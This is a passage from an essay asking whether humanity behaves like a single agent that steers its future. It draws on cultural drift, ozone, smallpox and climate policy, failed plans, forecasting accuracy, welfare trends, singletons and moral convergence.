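Assadi gives two reasons why this may not last. First, economic growth must eventually slow. An economy that grew by 2% a year for ten thousand years would become about 10⁸⁶ times larger, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If populations kept growing after economic growth slowed, incomes could fall back to subsistence. Second, technology now changes so fast that the best practices for one period are out of date before selection can spread them fully. If technology stabilised, selection could have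 time to spread them fully.

The first reason depends on continued population growth, and birth rates have fallen across most of the world. Assadi suggests that groups with many children might eventually outnumber everyone else, or that digital minds might copy themselves very quickly, but he considers both possibilities debatable.

### Hanson on cultural drift

In recent work, Hanson worries that selection is now too *weak*. *Our Big Oops* compares humanity to a driver who stays on the road only by seeing and reacting quickly enough for the curves and the car's speed. Cultures correct their course through variety and selection. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, and when one developed harmful customs, war, famine or disease soon let its neighbours replace it. Today a single elite culture influences most of the world, cultures hardly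 ever die, and the world economy doubles in less than twenty years.

Hanson accepts that selection still works well for technology and business methods, which individuals and firms can easily vary. He worries about shared norms that people can't easily change alone, such as those about marriage and children. According to *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a 2024 talk, Hanson holds that selection between cultures matters more than selection within them. Selection between cultures depends on differences between them. When the two villages have the same share of guards, nothing favours guarding, however useful it is.

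Hanson uses "drift" to cover chance changes, changes that activists promote without regard to whether they help a culture survive, and a return to the attitudes of foragers as wealth grows. Many of these changes are deliberate. Hanson lists democracy and less war among the results of the return to forager attitudes, so most people may welcome a change that is harmful in Hanson's sense.

Hanson predicts that low birth rates will shrink the world's population and economy in the coming centuries, that innovation will stop, and that religious groups with large families, such as the Amish, will take over. The Amish number roughly 400,000 and double about every twenty years. At that rate there would be some 13 billion in three hundred years, assuming they keep having large families and their children don't leave.

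*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by someone who interviewed Hanson, finds his forecast about innovation the least convincing part of his argument. The economist Charles Jones, whose model Hanson relies on, says its results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, leading researchers on cultural evolution, think universities and scientific institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. Hanson also granted that cheap, human-level AI could keep the economy growing, but doubted it would arrive in time. AI has since advanced so quickly that this doubt is hard to maintain.

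If Hanson is right about the present, selection has lost much of its control over culture, but people haven't necessarily gained that control. Activists may each know what they want and still together produce a culture that none of them intended.

### A race that fun needn't lose

The most pessimistic predictions assume that wanting anything besides growth is a serious handicap. Assadi describes a wave of settlers spreading through space, where those who use resources for anything except copying themselves and claiming territory gradually fall behind. Eventually, the universe might belong to beings whose main goal is to reproduce.

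The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that a civilisation with richer aims would lose very little in such a race. Assadi cites this argument when discussing defensive advantage. The civilisation could expand as fast as its rivals at first and turn to its other aims once it was safe. It might send out automated probes that build more probes wherever they land. Each probe must already carry a huge amount of information about navigation and engineering, so instructions to create happy, interesting lives later on would add almost nothing to its weight. If the instructions slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would be about a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling ten billion light-years. Even that delay would eventually matter in an endless race, but the expansion of the universe limits how far any probe can go.

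The plan requires the civilisation to put off most of what it wants for billions of years. It must also keep its aims unchanged throughout the journey and be able to defend the places it has settled once it stops competing. Computers can copy instructions far more accurately than living things copy genes, which helps preserve those aims, but nobody knows whether defence will be easy enough.

If Shulman is right, competition would leave room for fun but would not decide whose idea of fun prevails. The expanders and the changers could each launch probes with their own instructions, spread across the galaxy at the same speed, and fill different parts of it with quite different lives.

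## The historical record of collective foresight

People have sometimes foreseen a worldwide danger and acted before it arrived. Such cases are the best place to look for a civilisation that steers. A case counts as steering only if someone predicted an outcome, the prediction changed what people did, and that change altered the outcome. This excludes correct warnings that everyone ignored and efforts to prevent dangers that would have passed anyway.

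### The ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift up to that height, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, largely because of the theory. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing every spring. Molina and Rowland had identified the right chemicals, but researchers had expected the ozone to thin slowly, and no one had predicted the hole over Antarctica.

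Two years later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They signed before scientists had established what caused the hole. Halving CFC use would only have slowed the build-up of chlorine, but the treaty also requires members to review their controls against the latest science at least every four years, and they have tightened the controls many times since. A fund paid for by rich countries helps poorer ones switch to other chemicals. Rich countries had stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996, and the rest of the world followed by 2010.

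In *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (2009), Newman, Oman and colleagues simulated a world in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and their production grew by 3% a year. In the simulation, 17% of the ozone present in 1980 is gone by 2020, and 67% by 2065. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics holds steady until about 2053 and is almost gone five years later. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn more than doubles in the northern summer.

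This is good evidence that regulation changed the outcome, but it probably overstates what foresight added. People who had already lost 17% of their ozone would hardly have gone on raising production for another forty years. Without the 1974 warning they would have acted later, so what foresight added was the benefit of acting earlier. That benefit is still large, because one of the main CFCs stays in the air for more than a century and nobody can remove it.

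Some 230 scientists from 30 countries helped to prepare the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) for the treaty's members. It projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The executive summary of the 2026 assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

The treaty has also survived a breach. In 2018 researchers noticed that the air contained more CFC-11 than legal sources could explain. They traced at least half of the extra emissions to eastern China, and emissions then fell substantially. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimates that the breach had done little harm by then. If the producers had put most of the gas into insulating foam, which leaks for decades, and had taken ten years to stop, the ozone hole would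 have recovered about two years late.

A forecasting mistake has done more damage than the cheating. The treaty exempts ozone-destroying chemicals used as feedstock, the raw material for other products. Its drafters assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that use would decline. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026), Reimann, Western and colleagues estimated that 3.6% typically escapes and found that production had been rising. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. If nothing changes, ozone over the middle latitudes will recover about seven years later than it otherwise would.

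The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of whether the treaty is working. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranked the 2025 Antarctic hole among the five weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years, because an unusually strong ring of winds kept the air over the pole cold. Those two years alone would wrongly suggest that the treaty had stopped working. The right comparison for 2026 is the same weather with the chemicals at their peak level of 2000. NOAA (2026), the American agency that measures the hole with NASA, found that the hole would then have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger, or roughly 10–20%. Such comparisons may get harder to make. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the world is losing its ability to track the recovery.

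### Smallpox

Smallpox eradication began with a goal rather than a warning. A Soviet health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed it to the World Health Organization in 1958, but the effort went badly for some years because it lacked money. In 1966 the organisation's members approved, by a margin of two votes, an intensified programme with a first-year budget of about $2.4 million and a ten-year target. At the time smallpox was infecting 10 to 15 million people a year and killing perhaps 2 million.

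The original plan for eradicating smallpox was to vaccinate at least 80% of the people in every affected country. That is the threshold for a disease in which one patient infects five others when nobody is immune. Once more than 1 − 1/5 of the population is immune, each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, and the disease dies out. But India still had epidemics after hundreds of millions of vaccinations, because the people whom vaccinators missed tended to live close together.

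In eastern Nigeria in late 1966, a vaccine shortage led to a better method. The American doctor William Foege and his team couldn't vaccinate everyone, so they looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each patient. Smallpox disappeared from the region with fewer than half its people vaccinated. The method works because patients rarely infect anyone before they are visibly ill, and because the vaccine still protects people for a few days after exposure. The programme's managers gradually made it their main strategy. In India, more than 100,000 workers went from house to house showing people a picture of a child with smallpox, and they found thousands of unreported cases.

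The last person to catch smallpox naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977, ten months after the target date for eradication. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, after two years of searching for further cases. The programme cost about $300 million, roughly a third of it from abroad, while smallpox had been costing the world more than $1 billion a year.

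All three conditions hold here about as clearly as they ever do. Smallpox had been declining for a century and a half, but a disease doesn't usually drift to zero and stay there. But the participants didn't have a single will. Vaccinators in South Asia sometimes forced their way into houses and vaccinated people who resisted. The Soviet Union, which donated much of the vaccine, was also preparing smallpox as a weapon, according to Ken Alibek, a former senior official in its weapons programme.

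### Greenhouse gases

Scientists foresaw global warming earlier than ozone loss and in some ways more accurately. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6°C. He thought the doubling would take a very long time and that cold countries would benefit from the warming. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences led by Jule Charney estimated the warming at about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C, and 3°C is still the best estimate today.

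The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 warming projections published between 1970 and 2007 and found that ten matched the warming that followed. When they replaced each projection's assumed emissions with actual emissions, the number rose to 14. The modellers had predicted the atmosphere's response to emissions more accurately than how much people would emit.

Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. In 1997 rich countries accepted binding limits in the Kyoto Protocol, but the United States never ratified it and Canada later withdrew. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement each country sets its own pledge. Worldwide emissions are now more than 50 percent higher than in 1990.

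The UN Environment Programme's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) says that warming of more than 1.5°C is now "imminent and unavoidable". Returning to 1.5°C by 2100, after a peak of 1.7 or 1.8°C, would require countries to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Their pledges, if all kept, would cut emissions by 11–15%. Current policies lead to about 2.8°C of warming by the end of the century, and the pledges lead to 2.6°C (Eco-Business, *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*). The *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had put warming under the pledges at 2.3–2.5°C, so on this measure the outlook got slightly worse in a year.

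The size of the gap depends on which path is used to measure it. In 2035, emissions under the pledges will exceed the 1.5°C path by 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Measured against the path that the UN used a year earlier, the excess would be 25 billion tonnes. The gap is smaller because the new path starts its cuts in 2025 instead of 2020 and allows more warming on the way. The change is sensible, since nobody can cut past emissions, but when an agent moves its target after missing it, the smaller gap can look like progress.

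Climate policy has nevertheless had some effect. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year on average from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's (2026) summary of the new report. If the earlier rate had continued for ten years, emissions would now be about 9% higher than they are. Not all of this difference is due to policy, because the pandemic and slower growth in Chinese heavy industry also held emissions down. But some of it probably results from deliberate choices, such as Germany's decision in 2000 to pay generously for solar power, which created a market in which manufacturers learned to make panels cheaply. The UN's report says that solar and wind power have outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the UN projected more than 3°C of warming under the policies of the time. The projection has since fallen,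 but not to the level governments agreed to aim for.

### What separated the three

| | Ozone | Smallpox | Greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to change | A few dozen chemical companies and their customers | Health services in a few dozen countries | Nearly every firm, farm and household |
| Cost of the alternative | Modest, once companies had looked for one | A few cents a dose | Low for electricity, high for steel, cement and long flights |
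| How visible the problem was | A hole on satellite maps | A rash that anyone could recognise | Slow warming, mixed up with the weather |
| Enforcement | Limits on trade with countries that stayed out, and money for those that joined | Search teams, with occasional force | Public reporting of voluntary pledges |

Judging by these three cases, civilisation probably acts on foresight when few parties have to change, substitutes are cheap, everyone can see the problem and someone punishes cheats. The cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, because the conditions occurred together.

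The cost of substitutes may explain most of the difference between the ozone and climate cases. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost Americans about $21 billion and spare them harm worth more than $3,500 billion, mostly deaths from skin cancer. On those estimates, it would have been worth cutting CFCs even if no other country had followed. The treaty's trade limits then gave reluctant countries a reason to join. With carbon dioxide, a country that acts alone bears the whole cost of its cuts, while most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. If this is the main difference, the ozone case can be explained by many states having the same interest and good scientific advice, without assuming that humanity had an interest of its own.

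Costs can change, though. In the early 1980s, CFC makers said good substitutes would be hard to find, but they found them quickly once they expected regulation. Solar panels followed a similar course more slowly. A prediction can therefore change what people can afford as well as what they do, and a low cost today may be the result of earlier foresight.

### Plans that misfired

Ozone and smallpox are famous because they worked. To see how often large deliberate plans succeed, one has to look at failures as well.

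In 1955, three years before Zhdanov's proposal, the World Health Organization set out to eradicate malaria with the insecticide DDT. Cases fell sharply at first. Sri Lanka went from well over a million cases a year in the 1940s to 17 in 1963. It then stopped spraying, and by the end of the decade it had more than half a million cases. Elsewhere mosquitoes became resistant to DDT, and the programme had never seriously tackled most of Africa. The organisation gave up on worldwide eradication in 1969. Many of the same governments paid for both this campaign and the one against smallpox, so the difference in results owes more to the diseases than to how united humanity was.

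The worst failure was the Great Leap Forward, a plan for a whole society that China's leaders launched in 1958 to overtake British industry within fifteen years. They moved farmers into huge communes and had many of them make steel in backyard furnaces. Local officials competed to report record harvests, and the state used those reports to decide how much grain to take. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao Zedong dismissed him and continued it. Most estimates put deaths from the resulting famine between 15 million and 45 million.

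The planners had a goal, a forecast and an enormous capacity for joint action, but they had lost the ability to correct errors because everyone who knew about the failure was afraid to report it. A more unified civilisation could make this mistake on a larger scale, with no neighbours to show that another policy worked better.

China's one-child policy is a closer test of long-range foresight, because it started from a forecast. Around 1980 a group under the missile scientist Song Jian projected that China would have more than 4 billion people by 2080 if women went on having three children each. The government limited most urban couples to one child, and often enforced the limit with forced abortion and sterilisation. But the average number of children per woman had already fallen from nearly six to below three during the 1970s, and it also fell in many countries that had no such rule. The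 forecast changed what people did and may have altered the outcome, though demographers disagree about how many births the policy prevented. Within forty years the same government wanted more births. It ended the policy in 2015, China's population started to shrink in 2022, and officials now pay people to have children.

People often notice correctly that something is going wrong, as Song did in thinking that China's population couldn't grow for ever at its old rate, but it is much harder to find a remedy that does no harm. It seems to help if the goal is narrow and concrete. A vaccinator can see whether the outbreak has stopped, whereas someone building an ideal society can treat every setback as a reason to try harder. The French revolutionaries and the Soviet planners who forced farms into collectives were very sure of their theories, and killed a great many people in pursuing them.

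I wouldn't put much weight on this rule, since the campaign to eradicate malaria had a narrow, concrete goal and failed. Some very broad movements, such as the campaign against slavery, also changed the world largely as their members hoped. The historical sample is biased, because people remember the movements that identified a real problem and have mostly forgotten those that warned of dangers that never came. Still, the pattern is awkward for the collective-agent model, which has a very broad goal.

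### How far ahead experts can see

We know about historical cases because someone's prediction mattered. So to measure foresight, researchers have to collect predictions before anyone knows which will matter, and then score them all.

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking experts on politics and economics for probabilities of future events. He questioned 284 experts and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, they did only slightly better than someone who gave every possible outcome the same probability, and simple rules that extended recent trends beat almost all of them. Experts who explained the world through one big theory did worst, especially on long-range questions in their own field. Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

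Politics may be an unfairly hard subject to forecast because it has too many sudden changes, so Tetlock and three co-authors published a study in 2023 of things that change slowly. In 1988 and 1997, experts had estimated the chance that certain countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The study compared their forecasts with those of experts on other subjects who answered the same questions. The specialists were more accurate than the others on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

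Choosing a baseline is important here because such events are rare. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that 4 out of 100 countries acquire nuclear weapons over 25 years:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% for every country | 0.040 |
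| 4% for every country | 0.038 |
| 50% for eight suspects, including the right four, and 0% for the rest | 0.020 |

All three scores look excellent compared with the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% every time, but someone who knew only that change is rare could achieve most of that improvement. Of the three forecasts, only the last would help anyone decide where to send inspectors.

Population also changes slowly, and forecasters have a good record of predicting it. In 1958 the UN projected a world population of about 6.3 billion in 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. The projection was close partly because errors about birth and death rates in different countries cancelled out.

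The best long-range forecasts concern chemistry and physics, and forecasts of how people will respond are much worse. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't expected the Montreal Protocol to work as well as it did, and that he had been "pretty naive about the politics". The mistaken forecast about feedstock concerned industry, not the atmosphere. Civilisation's long-run future depends mostly on what people do, so its foresight is weakest where it matters most for the collective-agent model. Nobody has scored a large set of predictions made a century ahead, let alone a thousand years.

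Steering also requires predicting the effects of different policies, which these studies rarely test. An expert may know which countries are likely to build nuclear weapons without knowing which policy would stop them.

### Whether life has become more fun

A defender of the model could set all these cases aside and point to how much life has improved. The improvement is enormous on several measures.

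| | Around 1800 | 1990 | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children who die before the age of five | About 4 in 10 | 9% | Under 4% |
| Life expectancy at birth | About 30 years | 64 years | 73 years |
| People in extreme poverty | About three-quarters | 43% | About 10% |
| Average life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | Unknown | Unknown | Between 5 and 6 |

The recent figures for health come from the UN, and those for poverty from the World Bank, which counts people living on less than $3 a day at 2021 prices. The early figures are historians' estimates, and the one for poverty uses a different method, based on the cost of basic food and shelter. Progress on poverty has slowed a great deal in the past ten years, mainly because most people who are still extremely poor live in African countries with weak economic growth.

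Longer lives and children who survive are part of what Yudkowsky means by fun, or at least make it possible. Life satisfaction is a closer measure of fun itself. But Gallup has asked people around the world to rate their lives, on a ladder where ten is the best possible life, only since the mid-2000s, so there is no worldwide record of life satisfaction for the period in which health and income improved most.

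Economists disagree about whether rising income raises satisfaction. Richard Easterlin pointed out in 1974 that richer people in a country are happier than poorer people, but average happiness doesn't rise as the country grows richer. Income per person in the United States has more than doubled since the early 1970s, while the share of Americans who call themselves very happy has not risen and may have fallen. Easterlin argued that people judge their incomes against those of others, so nobody feels better off when everyone gets richer.

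Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers replied in 2008 that people in richer countries are much more satisfied than people in poorer ones. They argued that, with better data, satisfaction also rises with economic growth in most places, except the United States. Easterlin and his co-authors answered that satisfaction rises and falls with booms and recessions, which makes short-term data appear to show a long-run link, and that the link disappears over periods of ten years or more.

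Worldwide polling is still too recent to settle this. Angus Deaton's 2008 comparison of countries implies that doubling income goes with a rise of about 0.6 on the ladder. World income per person has grown by roughly 40% since Gallup began polling worldwide, so if the same relation held over time, satisfaction should have risen by about 0.3. A change that small is hard to distinguish from the effects of world events and changes in who answers. People may also shift their idea of the best possible life as they see more of how others live, so their ratings could stay flat even if their lives improved.

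There is strong evidence that people live longer and suffer less from hunger and disease, but much weaker evidence that they enjoy life more. Nobody tracks the other things on Yudkowsky's list, such as novelty and challenge, over time.

### Whose fun counts

These figures cover only humans. Farmers now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year, about ten for each person alive, and most of them are chickens. They kill more than ten times as many chickens as in 1961, when the total was around 7 billion. Estimates for farmed fish are rougher but centre on more than 100 billion a year. Perhaps three-quarters of farmed land animals live in intensive systems, where a meat chicken typically has floor space about the size of a sheet of office paper and grows so fast that its legs may fail.

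If animals' lives count, the direction of the trend depends on how much they count. Since 1961, the number of farmed land animals alive at any one time has risen by 26 billion, from about 7 billion to roughly 33 billion, while the number of people has risen by about 5 billion. Suppose that a typical person's life is good and a typical farmed animal's life is bad. This growth was then an overall gain only if a year of the animal's life is less than about a fifth as bad as a year of the person's life is good (5 ÷ 26 ≈ 0.19).

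Someone who thinks chickens feel very little will put the figure far below a fifth. Others will say that many cattle and sheep have decent lives, which would also raise the total, or that the sum leaves out gains to people who were already alive. Including fish would lower the total. I don't know how to settle these questions, but the claim of "more fun" clearly needs an answer to them, and most published measures of progress count only people, which assumes an answer.

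Animals suffer in intensive farms as a side effect of farmers and shoppers wanting cheap meat and eggs. Hardly anyone intended this suffering, though many farmers and shoppers know about it. Some governments have tried to reduce it. The European Union, for example, banned barren battery cages for hens from 2012. Despite such measures, the number of animals in intensive farms worldwide has kept rising.

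### From a welcome trend to evidence of steering

As with Smith's merchant, a result can be welcome even if no one steered towards it. To distinguish steering from private effort or luck, we have to compare the result with what would have happened otherwise.

In 1975, the demographer Samuel Preston compared countries with the same income in the 1930s and the 1960s and found that life expectancy was much higher in the 1960s. He estimated that income growth accounted for only 10–25% of the improvement in life expectancy. Most of the rest came from measures such as vaccines, insecticides and antibiotics, which people had adopted because they expected them to save lives. This is good evidence of foresight, but it is as consistent with many health ministries copying what worked as it is with a single plan.

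A target announced beforehand gives a stricter test. In 2000 governments adopted the Millennium Development Goals, one of which was to cut child mortality by two-thirds between 1990 and 2015. It fell by 53% worldwide. In sub-Saharan Africa, the yearly decline sped up from 1.6% in the 1990s to 4.1% after 2000. At the earlier rate, child mortality there would have fallen by about 21% over fifteen years instead of about 46%. Economic growth in Africa also picked up at the time, so the goals can't explain the whole difference. Randomised trials help to narrow down their effect. The trials had found that insecticide-treated bed nets cut child deaths by nearly a fifth, and donors then paid for hundreds of millions of nets, so part of the improvement can be traced from the goal through this funding to children's survival.

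In 2025 the United States and several European governments sharply cut their spending on health in poor countries. The Gates Foundation estimated that about 200,000 more children would die that year than the year before, the first such rise this century. If humanity as a whole is trying to reduce child deaths, we would expect other governments to replace much of the missing money, or the same governments to restore it once the data show the deaths. If each government is only following its own priorities, the money will return when those priorities change.

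## What would make civilisation more of an agent

If donor governments had agreed in 2024 to cover any gap that one of them left in poor countries' health budgets, the cuts of 2025 would have killed fewer children, because someone would have had the duty and the money to respond. That would have made humanity slightly more like an agent, at least on child survival. Humanity can also become less like an agent. If countries stop paying for the instruments that monitor the ozone layer, the next breach of the Montreal Protocol may go on for years before anyone notices.

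The collective-agent model could come to describe humanity better or worse over time, depending partly on what people choose to build or neglect. Several writers have asked what would make the model much more accurate, and whether that would be good.

### From blind forces to deliberate ones

*The Choice Transition*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas, begins with the forces that best explain the world at different dates. Ten billion years ago, the best explanation would have been physics. Ten million years ago it would have been biological evolution, and ten thousand years ago, as farming spread, it would have included culture. Each force produced the next without foresight. Natural selection, for example, didn't give apes larger brains so that their descendants could farm. The older forces still operate, but they explain less of what is new. Culture overtook biological evolution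 largely because it changes faster.

Some of these forces are blinder than others. A star has nothing like an aim. Early humans could plan a hunt, but they had no idea how big the world was, and people made cheese for thousands of years before they knew about bacteria. People today can foresee more, but not enough to choose where civilisation is going. People in the 1870s presumably didn't hope to leave their great-great-grandchildren a world with nuclear weapons, social media and a warming climate.

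Markets, arms races and natural limits such as the need for food account for part of this. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas add forces that people did choose but can't easily change, including legal systems, political institutions and corporations. For example, the framers of the United States Constitution deliberately made it hard to amend, and Americans now live with that decision in circumstances the framers couldn't have imagined. Deliberate choices can therefore come to act much like blind forces once the people who made them are gone.

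Steering in the essay's sense would require anticipating new forces and deciding which to allow. For example, people in 1995 would have had to foresee what social media funded by advertising would do to politics, and decide in advance whether to permit it and on what terms. The Choice Transition is the change to a world where this happens routinely. Whoever steers must control outside forces well enough to keep their position, and must also understand the forces that arise from their own activity, such as a bureaucracy that begins to serve itself.

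The essay expects the transition to happen if an agent or coalition with enough power meets three criteria:

- It is farsighted enough to understand and shape the emergence of new forces.
- It cares significantly about long-term consequences.
- It can coordinate to carry out what it thinks would be good.

Foresight and coordination are also two of the collective-agent model's five assumptions. Caring about the long term is a weaker condition than having a common preference, since two people can both care about the year 3000 and want opposite things for it. A coalition that met all three criteria and had enough power would also satisfy the model's dominance assumption.

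Cotton-Barratt and Douglas judge that the world as a whole "falls far short on all three fronts". The record on greenhouse gases and expert forecasting supports this judgement. They stress that the shortfall is a matter of degree, because people already have some foresight, concern for the distant future and ability to cooperate. Their examples of serious attempts to shape the world include the abolition of slavery, the founding of the United Nations and the creation of the internet. But how many supporters the attempts had and how competent those supporters were don't explain very well which attempts succeeded, and all of them had important consequences that nobody expected.

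They still think that some agent will very probably bring about a Choice Transition eventually. Technology may improve foresight and coordination, and people who care about the distant future are more likely than others to put effort into shaping what later generations want. They accept that the world's complexity might instead grow faster than anyone's foresight.

A reader's comment on the essay raises a harder problem. Most of the forces that steering would have to control are forms of competition, and competition can start again anywhere, including among the people and ideas that do the steering. Learning itself seems to involve trying variations and keeping the ones that work. To keep learning, a steering power would have to let some competition continue while making sure that it never got out of hand. A football league does this by letting teams compete but banning bribery, though it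 has to manage only one kind of contest. "Very probably" therefore seems too confident.

### Why many choosers might be enough

A Choice Transition doesn't require a single chooser. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas argue that a world of people with very different preferences would have gone through one if those people could foresee disruptive changes and agree to avoid them. Individuals could still make most decisions for themselves. A liberal democracy with a well-informed electorate might qualify.

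The town where everyone took antibiotics and ended up worse off shows how little agreement this needs. The townspeople have to see the loss coming and keep to an agreement to ration the drug, but they don't have to agree on what a good life is. In the same way, the expanders, stayers and changers could prevent the futures they would all hate while still disagreeing about which future is best.

If this is right, civilisation could gain a good deal of control over its direction without having the common preference that the collective-agent model assumes. The future could also follow a plan that isn't humanity's, if it were steered by a single dominant state, an immortal dictator or an artificial intelligence, all of which the essay lists as things that might end up in control.

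### One decision-maker at the top

The most direct way to make humanity more unified would be to give it a single highest authority, which Bostrom (2005) calls a singleton in *What is a Singleton?*. It must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it must have effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

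A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It might not have a headquarters. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, Bostrom would count the values and the people who hold them as a single agency. A moral code that required its followers to favour one another could have a similar effect. Once enough people followed it and could spot those who didn't, everyone else would have a selfish reason to join.

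These arrangements can all solve global coordination problems, which is attractive given the history of climate policy. A singleton could end arms races, stop rival settlers from using up the resources of space in a rush to claim them, and change which traits competition rewards.

According to an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site about effective altruism, humanity would be a singleton if it behaved roughly like a coherent agent. Bostrom's two powers don't guarantee such coherence. A world emperor who crushes every revolt, collects every tax and spends the money on palaces has both powers, yet he may never think beyond his own lifetime, and his heirs may tear down whatever he builds. Supremacy doesn't give a ruler accurate forecasts either. Mao had no serious rival inside China when local officials sent him false harvest figures. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas make a similar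 distinction, and add that a singleton with no long-term preferences is more likely to let its control lapse.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection would make one easier to establish, while wider use of cryptography might make it harder. A catastrophe could also create support for one, as the two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. Those precedents are weak evidence, though, because governments gave neither body anything close to the powers a singleton needs, even after tens of millions of deaths.

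### Whether people would come to want the same future

Humanity would be far easier to unite if people who thought for long enough ended up with the same aims. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, examines how likely this is. They assume that a mostly-great future, meaning one that achieves most of the value it could, is a narrow target. Agreement alone would get us there only if most people with power reached an accurate view of what makes the future good and wanted to act on it. Wanting particular good things isn't enough, because someone who helps the poor simply because she wants to help them will carry on even if she learns that something else would do more good.

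People already agree about the value of health, wealth and freedom, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this agreement may not last. These goods are useful for almost any purpose, so people with quite different ultimate aims all want them for now. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that people should get what they want will both be glad to see malaria cured. But the further technology advances, the more their recommendations will differ. Once every disease is curable and technology can redesign minds, the first may recommend a state of unbroken bliss in which nobody has any desires left to satisfy, and the second will be appalled.

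Past moral progress is also less encouraging than it seems. People judge history by values that history gave them, so it naturally looks to them like an improvement. Some agreement has come more from pressure than from insight. In 1890, after a long United States government campaign against polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation ending the practice, which most Mormons now disapprove of. Much of the progress that nearly everyone welcomes also depended on wronged people being able to protest and strike. Chickens can't do either, and future engineers might design digital minds that never complain.

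The main argument takes the form of a dilemma about the nature of morality:

1. Either some moral views are correct whatever anyone thinks of them, or none are.
2. If some are, the correct view will probably strike most people as strange. They may accept it without wanting to act on it, or avoid learning it in case it changes what they want.
3. If none are, nothing draws people with different starting points towards the same conclusion.
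4. Either way, most people probably won't come to aim at the same narrow target.

In the second case, even a great deal of agreement would not be enough. Two people who decided that only pleasure counts would still have to agree on which experiences are the most pleasant, including experiences that no one has ever had, and on what sort of brain or computer should have them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

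Great wealth might help, because people who have everything they want for themselves may spend the rest on others. The evidence so far is discouraging. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Some selfish wants also have no natural limit. Someone who wanted to collect galaxies, for example, could want the millionth as much as the first.

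The argument depends almost entirely on the target being narrow. Someone who believes that many quite different futures would be nearly as good as the best one can accept every step of the dilemma and still be optimistic, because on that view rough agreement would be enough.

### Whether trade could do as well

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in bargains between people who want different things. A multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait could end up with most of them, despite having a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most of the owners would rather have the money. People can make similar trades for moral reasons. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob hates litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie's promise to stop littering, and both will think the world has improved.

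One such trade would give the expanders the stars and let the stayers keep the Earth. Groups can also share resources without dividing them. If one group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom, they can create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. The people with the right moral view wouldn't need to be a majority, since a small group can achieve a great deal if others will give it what it cares about most for little in return. The essay considers cases where people with the right view hold as little as a millionth of all power.

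Bargains become much less valuable when both sides have unlimited wants. If two groups each want every galaxy for incompatible purposes, neither has much to offer the other. Similar aims don't necessarily help. Two people who want to fill the universe with temples to different gods will find it harder to bargain with each other than with someone who wants to protect forests.

It therefore matters how common altruists are among people with unlimited wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people who value each extra galaxy as much as the last as they are in the whole population. If 1% of everyone is altruistic, for example, about 10% of this group would be. Altruists would be overrepresented because few other people currently care what happens on such a large scale. But altruists also disagree with one another, so the correct view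 might have a much smaller share.

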